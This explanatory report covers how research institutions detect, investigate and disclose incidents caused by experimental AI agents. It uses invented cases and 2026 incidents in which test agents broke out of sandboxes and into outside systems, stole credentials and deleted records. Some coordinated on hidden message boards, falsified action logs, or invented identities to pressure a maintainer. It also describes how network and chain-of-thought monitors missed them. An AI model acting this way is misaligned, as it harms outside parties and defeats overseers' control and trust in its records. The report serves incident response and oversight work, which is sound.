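# How research institutions should investigate and report incidents caused by experimental AI

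## What counts as an incident, and who in an institution deals with it now?

An experimental AI system is a model or agent that someone is training, testing or studying and has not yet released for general use in that form. Universities, AI companies and public testing institutes run such systems, and occasionally one harms somebody or acts outside the limits its operators set. Investigating an incident means stopping the event, securing the evidence, finding the cause, telling the people affected and publishing what others could learn. Airlines, hospitals and biological laboratories have had procedures for this for decades, but AI research mostly has not. This gap became hard to ignore in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world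 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins by its Claude models at three other organisations.

Two smaller cases, both invented, show the everyday difficulty better.

A university ecology group asks an AI model to fill the gaps in the group's survey data, and gives it an email account and editing rights to a foreign museum's database of river fish. Overnight, the model emails 140 strangers in the group's name to ask for unpublished records. Few reply, and the model then overwrites 600 entries in the museum's database with its own estimates.

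A company is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks. Its engineers tried to cut the test machine off from the internet but missed one connection. The model finds the connection, logs in to a stranger's cloud storage with a password the owner had left on a public web page, and keeps its working files there. The owner doesn't notice. Eleven days later, an engineer finds the login while reading old records for another purpose.

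Both systems are agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The company's machine is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to prevent anything a model does there from having an effect outside. An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at one test task. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs to find its three incidents. The engineer was reading a transcript, the record of the instructions, reasoning, actions and results in an agent's run. The reasoning is called the chain of thought, and is text that a model writes before it acts or answers.

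### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries whose policy standards many governments borrow. An AI incident is any event, series of events or situation in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

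Near misses count as hazards. So do conditions that have not yet produced any event, because Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's design, training and operating context among hazards. The company's forgotten connection was a hazard from the day somebody left it open, before any model ran on the machine.

The definition includes experimental systems because it covers development as well as use, though Perset and Aranda's example of harm before deployment is training on copyrighted material, which is quite different from an agent in a stranger's account. The museum's case fits easily because someone's property was damaged. The storage account is harder to classify because the model took and broke nothing, and the owner is unaware of what happened. This might be harm to property or a violation of the right to privacy, but someone would have to argue the point. The OECD's public incident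 monitor seems to lean towards counting such cases. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is based on a malfunction that "directly caused unauthorized access".

An institution is better off avoiding this argument, because when the engineer finds the login, nobody knows yet whether the model did harm, and finding out is part of the work. A wider working definition is therefore more useful: an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour led to harm or to unauthorised access or action. Both invented cases are incidents under this definition. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, because someone stopped it or it happened to do no harm. Both cases would have been near misses if the museum's software had rejected the 600 changes and the stranger's password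 had been out of date.

A containment failure occurs when a system acts or communicates outside the environment that its operators built to confine it, whether by its own effort or because somebody misconfigured the environment. The real cases of 2026 include both kinds. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's went through a connection that was open by mistake. An event counts as a containment failure regardless of what the system did once it was outside. The invented company had a containment failure, but the university did not, because its agent did all its damage with email and editing rights that it had by design. An institution that watches only for containment failures would miss the university's case.

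These distinctions have practical effects, because people monitor, report and investigate whatever the definition covers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened, while others, such as the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, also include near harm. It also finds no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries treat such tracking as a regular part of detection. Anthropic's review, for example, counted the break-ins but gave no figure for runs in which a model came upon an open connection and left it alone. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the good record was luck.

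Sidhu and colleagues also ask when a single incident begins and ends. Anthropic counted four runs against the same organisation as one incident. OpenAI defined its incident by dates, 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. One of OpenAI's own teams had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but OpenAI recounts those earlier events as background. The boundary matters because, if the incident is taken to start in May, the company's handling of the early signs becomes part of what went wrong.

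### Why experimental systems are a special case

Much of the writing on AI incidents is about released products. Sidhu and colleagues, for instance, discuss monitoring only for systems already in service. An investigator used to working on released products will find several habits from that work unhelpful when investigating experimental AI.

Testers often switch safeguards off on purpose, because they learn little about the worst a model could do from a version that refuses. OpenAI ran its July tests without the classifiers (programs that screen a model's activity for dangerous work) that guard its public products. Anthropic also left off its classifiers and usual monitoring, though its models kept their safety training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test can fall more than a hundredfold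 when it runs with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. So the good behaviour of a released product is weak evidence about the experimental version. When testers also switch off monitoring, there may be no alarm on the runs where one matters most.

The system may also be secret. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders could not run it or look up its documentation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing incident reporting relies largely on public information and so lacks what investigators most want, such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history. There may be no public information about an unreleased model, and an outside investigator then depends on the institution even to learn that the model exists.

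The victims may not know about the experiment either, whereas a patient in a drug trial at least knows there is a trial. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach when it published had not noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face did notice, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that even a capable victim may be unable to identify the source alone. Its staff could tell that an autonomous agent was at work but not which model drove it, and they reported the matter to law enforcement as they would any attack. In the invented case, the museum would see only 600 edits from a valid account. An institution that investigates only after receiving a complaint may therefore never investigate some incidents.

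Unlike a flight recorder's data, an agent's transcript includes reasoning that the agent itself wrote during the conduct under investigation. This reasoning can help investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which a model's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat. But the reasoning can also be wrong about the facts, as when one Claude model concluded that the real internet was a simulation. An agent with enough access may also alter the record. Greenblatt reports that agents in the OpenAI case tried to tamper with logs. They were apparently trying to get a cheat past the test's scorer, not to deceive investigators, but a falsified log would mislead investigators too. Institutions therefore need some records that the agent cannot write to.

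### Three jobs after an incident

An institution can name an event and still not know what to do next. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident but states that it gives no specific guidance on corrective action.

Somebody has to handle the emergency response, which means stopping the agent, cutting off its access and warning whoever is at risk. Somebody also has to run a learning review to work out, without assigning fault, how the event happened and how to prevent a repeat. If a person or institution may have broken a rule, an accountability inquiry has to decide whether they did and what the consequences should be.

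Giving all of these jobs to the same people is a problem because each job needs conditions that the others tend to spoil. Still, those people would know the system best, and a small laboratory has few others to ask.

Emergency response has to be fast, and working fast can destroy evidence. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt an internal server that agents had been misusing in early July, and in doing so cleared the messages the agents had left for one another. They had kept the old server's storage, which is good practice. A responder who must also produce the finding of fault has reason to delay shutting a system down, or to remove evidence while cleaning up.

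A learning review depends on candour. Suppose the doctoral student who set up the fish agent gave it full editing rights because read-only access had been broken for weeks and everyone in the group shared one login. That is probably the most useful fact in the case. The student will tell it to a reviewer who wants to fix the login but will hesitate to tell one who reports to the dean. This is why software engineering has a custom in which colleagues reconstruct a failure without looking for a culprit, which Anthropic was referring to when it wrote of its "blameless postmortem culture".

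Accountability needs nearly the opposite: named people, a stated allegation, a chance to answer it, and a judge with no stake in the result. Emergency responders have a stake because their own decisions may be under review. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' activity and advised that there was no need to stop the test. That may have been sensible given what they knew, but they shouldn't be the ones to judge it. An inquiry also can't fairly use what people said under a promise of no blame. If it does so once, people will say very little in the next learning review.

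However, separating the three jobs is slow and expensive, and witnesses tire of telling the same story. Some of this can be avoided if all three jobs use one timeline and one set of transcripts, so long as statements given in confidence stay with the learning review. There is little direct evidence from AI on whether this arrangement works, so the case for it rests on reasoning like the above and on experience in other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, compares systems run by regulators with systems run by other agencies, and treats the anonymity of reporters as a basic design choice. Both choices affect whether the person who hears a report can also punish the person who made it.

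### Who would get the two cases today

The university's information security office protects the university's accounts and network. In this case, nobody stole a login or broke in. The office would disable the agent's account if asked, which is useful, but it would then reasonably close the ticket.

The ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) protects the people whom researchers study. The agent wrote to 140 people, but only to get their fish records, not information about the people themselves, so they are probably not research subjects in the board's sense. The biosafety committee is in some ways the most promising candidate, because it expects accidents and has a routine for reporting them. But it covers pathogens and engineered genetic material, and this incident involved only data about organisms.

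That leaves the research integrity officer, who handles fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Six hundred made-up values in a scientific database resemble fabrication, but no researcher made them up, and misconduct rules require a judgment about a person's state of mind. The officer might or might not consider how carelessly the group supervised its agent.

So each office could correctly decline the case under its own rules. The head of the research group would then be responsible for telling the museum which entries are false and writing to the 140 strangers, but also has the most reason to keep the incident quiet.

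In the company, by contrast, three teams could each claim the case. The security team mainly watches for intruders and leaked secrets. It may get no alert when an agent leaves a test machine that holds nothing of value, and if it does find the activity, it could mistake it for a normal test. The safety team would treat the login as a finding about the model and describe it in an evaluation report, but it does not normally contact outsiders about their storage accounts. The legal team would decide whether anyone does, but it acts for the company, and cautious lawyers tend to advise saying little until the facts are known. If a contractor built the sandbox, the company and the contractor may each think the other checked the connections. Anthropic traced its own open connection to a misunderstanding of this kind with Irregular, the firm whose test environment it was using.

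OpenAI's account of its own case supports much of this. The company concluded that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The leaders who ran its response in early July did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI has since committed to specifying which teams must join a response and who may pause a run, isolate a system, approve a restart or coordinate how affected people are told. OpenAI is one of the largest AI companies and was still writing these rules in August 2026, and a university laboratory with one agent and a shared login is unlikely to have any.

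## How were the incidents of 2026 detected, handled and disclosed?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. At least three times before that, people at OpenAI had seen agents take unauthorized actions, but the company never paused the cybersecurity tests for more than a couple of days in response.

### Three missed warnings at OpenAI

According to OpenAI, an agent left the first stray file on 20 April, on a shared internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The first message from one agent to others followed on 12 May. Investigators worked out these dates afterwards, and OpenAI gives no indication that anyone noticed the file or the message at the time.

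The internal team that noticed the forbidden internet access in late May also saw an agent using the server as a message board. Neither the technical report nor OpenAI's accompanying post identifies the team or explains what it did next. The agents had already affected outsiders on 26 May, when they created a repository on Hugging Face with access tokens that users of the platform had exposed publicly. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in. But unauthorised use of a stranger's account is an incident under the working definition, so Hugging Face had its first incident more than six weeks before the break-in.

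The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and it reached the staff responsible for responding. They traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and saw that agents were using the server both to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. They may not have known that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, since OpenAI describes finding evidence of that only on 5 July.

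The agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July, which forced investigators to look again. The next day they found an unauthorised user account and other traces of administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the maker of the server's software, and on 7 July it restarted the cybersecurity tests.

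The repair fixed the server competently but did not deal with the agents that had taken it over and were passing notes to each other on it. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. This is odd, because responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, on 27 June. So the knowledge existed in at least two places in the company but did not reach the leaders of the July response. By 8 July agents were online again and had built a second board.

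The on-call staff deserve some leniency, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing roughly what the test requires, and stopping a large run is expensive. OpenAI seems unsure how much to blame the early decisions. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its post of the same day says they "should have" and adds that weaknesses in escalating the warnings contributed to the incident.

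OpenAI has since reversed the default. The most severe alerts now page someone at any hour, and responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Whether this rule would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on what counts as a false positive, because the responders that day knew the scanning was real but didn't think it mattered.

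OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which did not cover these tests in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had already seen the incident when it improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week beginning Monday 13 July and disclosed it on Thursday 16 July. The alarm came from software that uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight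 model, which anybody can download and run, and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. They advise others to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident.

Hugging Face could not have seen how many agents were behind those events. Greenblatt says that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them, and that about 700 joined the attack. These figures are estimates because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because their data missed a small part of the activity.

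On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the attacker was its own AI. Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator access to a computing cluster on 19 July.

That day a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving the server's credentials. The responders at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. They began stopping ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They wrote to Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that the name of OpenAI's server had appeared in its evidence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now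 we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. It is also a good argument for warning people early, because OpenAI sent the message before it understood the incident and might have taken much longer to understand it without the reply.

Switching everything off took another nine days. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July staff had reported all work with the main model's family shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the family had been reported shut down, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. OpenAI evidently had not known where all the copies were, and an institution cannot withdraw a model without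 knowing that.

### A disclosure in instalments

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident to the public on 21 July, the day after it found the link, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. This was quick, and OpenAI labelled the findings preliminary. But the notice omitted the sightings in May and June and the server takeover. It also credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July but would have given readers too favourable an impression of the previous two months.

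The account then changed in stages. Within three days, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted far more detail, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July OpenAI clarified that the "pre-release model" in its first notice was the internal prototype, not an upcoming product. In the same update it disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It mentioned further incidents only in brackets, as "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". Hugging Face published its own longer report at about this time, 23 pages according to Fortune (2026), with contributions from OpenAI.

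OpenAI described the earlier incidents in training on 5 August, in a talk at the security conference Black Hat, and published the full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. The report is frank in places and makes admissions of a kind that companies don't usually invent, but nearly everything known about who saw what, and when, comes from OpenAI. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research covered the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt notes that it did not cover the incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's investigation process. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI lists it among the experts retained to assist its lawyers. So no independent investigator has published an account of the decision of 27 June. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*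 (2026), from a security advisory firm, likewise finds gaps in monitoring and governance behind the missed warnings, and reports its experts' complaint that it is still unsettled what standards the industry should adopt.

### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

Anthropic's incidents triggered no alarm; staff found them by reviewing old cybersecurity runs. They began the review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, to see whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. They found transcripts suggesting that it had, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, before it knew the extent of the damage. By Friday it had identified three incidents, in six of 141,006 runs. It notified the three organisations and its contractor Irregular on Monday 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

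The earliest of these break-ins dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months or more. The victims who could be reached had noticed nothing. However, PyPI, the public registry of software for the programming language Python, had removed a malicious package that the model published in one run. PyPI's automatic defences took it down after about an hour, presumably treating it as an ordinary malicious package. By then 15 systems had downloaded and run it, including one at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered.

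Once Anthropic began searching, its timing compared well with OpenAI's. It found the incidents in a day and published six days later. It waited from Friday to Monday to tell the victims, which is harder to justify because some of the runs had extracted working credentials, but the delay probably made little difference since three months had already passed.

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search a very large body of transcripts, but the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff found the missing set while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation. It contained a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed this incident in a later assessment, published after 31 August, and says it has now notified everyone affected.

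This discovery came from having to put the records together for outside investigators, before the investigators had started. An institution that never expects to hand over its transcripts has less reason to check whether it has them all.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. These included records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then read the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

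Finding the four known cases shows that the method works on cases like them, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The first pass might have missed an agent that did damage without leaving a trace of a public address. The second pass used one Claude model to judge the conduct of others. A different set of monitors that Anthropic tested, which read chains of thought, missed the PyPI incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation also convinced the monitor. The large search did catch that incident. However, "similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic's summary gives no count of those.

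The first report also understated what had happened. In July Anthropic described its most serious case as the theft of credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the later assessment, the same model had "downloaded user data in bulk, and deleted records". The July report does not mention deletion, which is a different kind of harm. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation of the models' behaviour and attributed its overconfidence to wanting to publish quickly.

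Anthropic still had good reason not to wait until the search was complete, because three organisations would have gone for weeks without knowing that someone had been in their systems. It had also warned readers in July that details might change. But it could have explained how it had picked the 141,006 runs and that an AI agent had done the searching. The figure looked like a complete count, and readers had no way to tell that it wasn't.

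Anthropic's search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, seems to have led to the discovery of an incident that OpenAI hadn't known about. Irregular, which ran tests for both companies, notified OpenAI of the incident on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) described it on 4 August in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. The name of a made-up target had again matched a real web address, and the test environment had again had internet access by mistake. An OpenAI model had broken into a real website and used credentials it found there. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents involving other laboratories, which the post does not name.

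### The UK institute's four days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also had an incident that week. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August describes a test of seven models, run as agents, whose task was to break into two simulated networks and find hidden data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' misuse filters to be off. The incident involved no escape from a sandbox or other containment failure.

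On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reading the agent's transcript and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Over the next few days, it reviewed all 122 runs, partly with automated tools and partly by hand.

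The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. AISI states that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most were part of one long effort by one agent, which invented several identities to press a project's maintainer into accepting its code. The number of runs with unsanctioned actions is perhaps more useful. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

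All the serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that the margin was narrow. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in an isolated environment. Outsiders had also noticed parts of the agent's work, but they had little way of knowing that a government institute was behind it.

An hour from alert to containment is very good, and three days from the first action to the alert is the shortest delay of any case with known dates. AISI doesn't claim much credit for the three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, which happened to flag the agent's use of Tor, and nothing was monitoring the agents themselves as they worked. An agent that drew less attention might have continued until the test ended.

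The institutions may also have missed a chance to learn from each other. AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its own models had done with their filters off. AISI says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic, whose model took most of the actions, had stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July but did not announce this until 30 July, when AISI's incident was over. Neither organisation's report mentions a private warning between those dates. A warning would have given AISI a reason to revisit that judgement, but it might not have helped, because Anthropic's problem came from a connection that should have been closed, while AISI had opened its connection deliberately.

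AISI told GitHub, the platform where most of this took place, before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert, and the public learned of it a day later. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, and Hugging Face had reported its own break-in before anybody knew whose agents were responsible. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools, but both reports are evidence against that.

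### An incident inside a research paper

The oldest of these cases got the least formal report. *Let It Flow* is a long technical paper from December 2025 about ROME, a model that its developers trained to carry out programming tasks as an agent. In the middle of a chapter on training data, the paper says the team met urgently early one morning because the firewall of Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers, had flagged a burst of security violations. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

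The developers first assumed they had an ordinary security problem, either a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the agent's logs showed that it had started the actions itself. It had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address, although neither was part of any task it had been given.

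The investigation is a model for others because its conclusion rests on a match between two separate sources, the firewall's records and the agent's logs. The published account, however, leaves out most of what an outsider would want to know. It gives no dates, no number of runs and no indication of how long the activity lasted. Nor does it mention anyone finding out who owned the outside address, or telling them. The developers later analysed the logs and built training examples to discourage such behaviour, which is why the account appears in a chapter on data, where someone searching for AI incidents would have had little reason to look. Still, they published when they could easily have avoided it, and they called for others to study the problem.

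### The cases side by side

The table measures time from the first known unauthorised action that affected an outsider, and then from the day the institution recognised a problem. For OpenAI, that day is 19 July, when it began the response that uncovered the break-in, though the earlier warnings would support an earlier date. The first outside service its agents broke into in July was an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, on 9 July.

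| Case | Who noticed | Days to detection | Days from detection to telling victims | Days from detection to publication | What people first missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face; then OpenAI's security monitoring | 10 from the first July break-in; 54 from the first writes to Hugging Face in May | 1 for Hugging Face; OpenAI was still notifying other services after 9 | 2 for the first notice; 38 for the full report | The May sighting, the 27 June alert and the meaning of the 5 July takeover |
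| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About 85 to 115 for the earliest | 3 | 6 | The open internet connection; in the first report, the deleted records |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic, assembling transcripts for METR | About 180 to 240 | Not given | Not given; after 31 August | A whole set of transcripts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own network monitoring | 3 | No more than 7 for GitHub; date not given | 7 | The growing risk of open internet access |
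| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not given | No notice mentioned | Not given; paper of December 2025 | That the agent was the source |

The ranking by speed depends on the starting date. OpenAI published faster than anyone else after its alert, but looks much worse when measured from May. Anthropic was slow to discover its incidents, then quick to report them. An institution that announces only how fast it acted after discovery is choosing the more favorable measure, so readers also need the date of the first sign.

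Network and server monitoring tools raised the alarms at OpenAI, at AISI and in the ROME case, each time after an agent had done something conspicuous, such as scanning or crashing a server. No institution caught its agents by following their actions or reasoning as they worked. Anthropic's agents triggered no alarms at Anthropic, although each of its seven runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given someone ample time to step in. Network alarms can also lead responders to the wrong diagnosis. The ROME team looked for an intruder and OpenAI's July responders repaired a server, but in both cases the cause was an agent the institution itself was running.

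All the dates in the table come from institutions that either received an alert or searched for incidents. In July, Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their transcripts as it had done. AISI said in August that it was auditing its past evaluations, and OpenAI has reviewed millions of its models' runs, mainly to study how the behaviour arose. Even Anthropic's search missed an incident at first, so a laboratory that has never searched can conclude very little from having no known incidents.

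## How can investigators find out why a model did it?

After an institution establishes what its agent did, it has to find out why, because the right fix depends on the cause. If the only problem was an open connection, engineers can close it. If the model also tends to attack strangers when it cannot finish a task, closing the connection does not remove that tendency, and another mistake could let the model act on it again. Investigators need records from the time of the incident to distinguish these cases, as well as experiments if they can still run the model.

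### Records to keep

Ezell and colleagues divide the useful records into activity logs, system documentation and tool records. An activity log is a full, timestamped transcript. It also covers the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the web pages and files the agent read, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its commands. System documentation covers the model's exact version and settings, how the developers trained it, and what they changed between versions. Tool records cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before and afterwards.

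In the invented fish case, that last item would be the original versions of the 600 museum entries that the agent overwrote. The museum may have a copy, but the university probably doesn't. Different parties often hold different pieces of evidence. A commercial developer holds the model's training history and often its full chain of thought, while the people who set up the agent know which accounts and permissions they gave it. Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report should contain redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools. Developers and deployers would keep the complete records and show them to investigators on request.

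They propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins, or setting a longer period from the start if an agent handles something risky, such as a user's accounts. As an example of current practice, they cite Anthropic's 2025 default of keeping customers' data for 30 days, or for up to two years after a breach of its usage policies. That default did not apply to Anthropic's own tests. If it had, the company would probably never have found its January incident. Long retention costs money and accumulates personal data. Privacy is less of a concern for experimental runs because few of the prompts come from the public, though the transcript of a break-in may contain the victim's data.

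Investigators need more than a transcript to rerun an incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating model behaviour, says they need at least the message history and snapshots of the file system. The agent may also have used live outside services that have since changed, so the post suggests having a language model imitate their replies. Even with the same input, a model can act differently each time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an earlier forensic study of an agent, which treats this variation as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Investigators therefore have to rerun a situation many times and report how often the model repeats the behaviour.

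Investigators also need to be able to run the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype that made up about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. This was sensible containment, but Greenblatt reports that the outside investigators could not query the prototype and that, according to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't either. An institution that wants to know why a model misbehaved should plan to keep an isolated copy that investigators can run.

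### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three kinds. System factors are choices in a model's design and training, which stay the same wherever people use it. Contextual factors come from the particular task, its tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or carried out. System and contextual factors help produce these errors, which come last in the causal chain.

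The January incident at Anthropic has all three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to retrieve a secret from a machine in a hacking exercise. It accidentally made the machine unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it reached the real internet, broke into a stranger's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of budget.

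The open internet connection and the instructions were contextual factors. The instructions said there was no connection and didn't specify which machines the model was allowed to target. The broken exit command was a system factor because it was a fault in the scaffolding. The model's cognitive errors were making its target unreachable and then mistaking a stranger's machine for part of the exercise. It described its targets as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, suggested they might be unrelated in about 1 per cent, and never questioned whether it had permission.

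Ezell and colleagues admit that the borders between these categories are loose. The exit command could also count as a faulty tool, which would make it context. They also stress that "cognitive" describes observable behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind. The sorting is useful mainly because it directs people to different repairs. Anthropic has some evidence that exits matter, though few investigators of a break-in would start with the exit command. In another incident, an internal research model went looking for new targets after the test environment automatically shut down its original target. Anthropic replayed that moment with an added instruction that the model could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model did so within four turns in every replay. When Anthropic added the instruction later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet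 was real, the model gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of replays.

A root cause is an underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened, and whose removal would prevent a repeat. The open connection meets the first criterion, because Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred in a properly sealed environment. It meets the second less well, because AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model misbehaved there too.

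### Missing and altered records

Investigators also have to check whether their records are complete and true. Greenblatt and the METR staff found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. The cases they found were small, obvious trials. They saw no subtle or large-scale falsification, but acknowledge that skilled tampering would be hard to detect. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because resetting its machine had wiped the recent history.

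They estimated the gaps by comparing two sources, as the ROME team had done. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. Greenblatt concludes from this that the agents in the collection produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of it. Any institution can do a check like this if it keeps two records of the same events in different places.

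The choice of transcripts also matters. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can't show how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then revised their report substantially.

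Two smaller faults would have been easy to avoid. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and test their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI also didn't copy the message board until 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the computers that hosted it. The messages are unlikely to have been altered before they were copied, but nobody can rule it out. Copying the board continuously to a separate store would have removed this doubt.

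### Mistake or misalignment?

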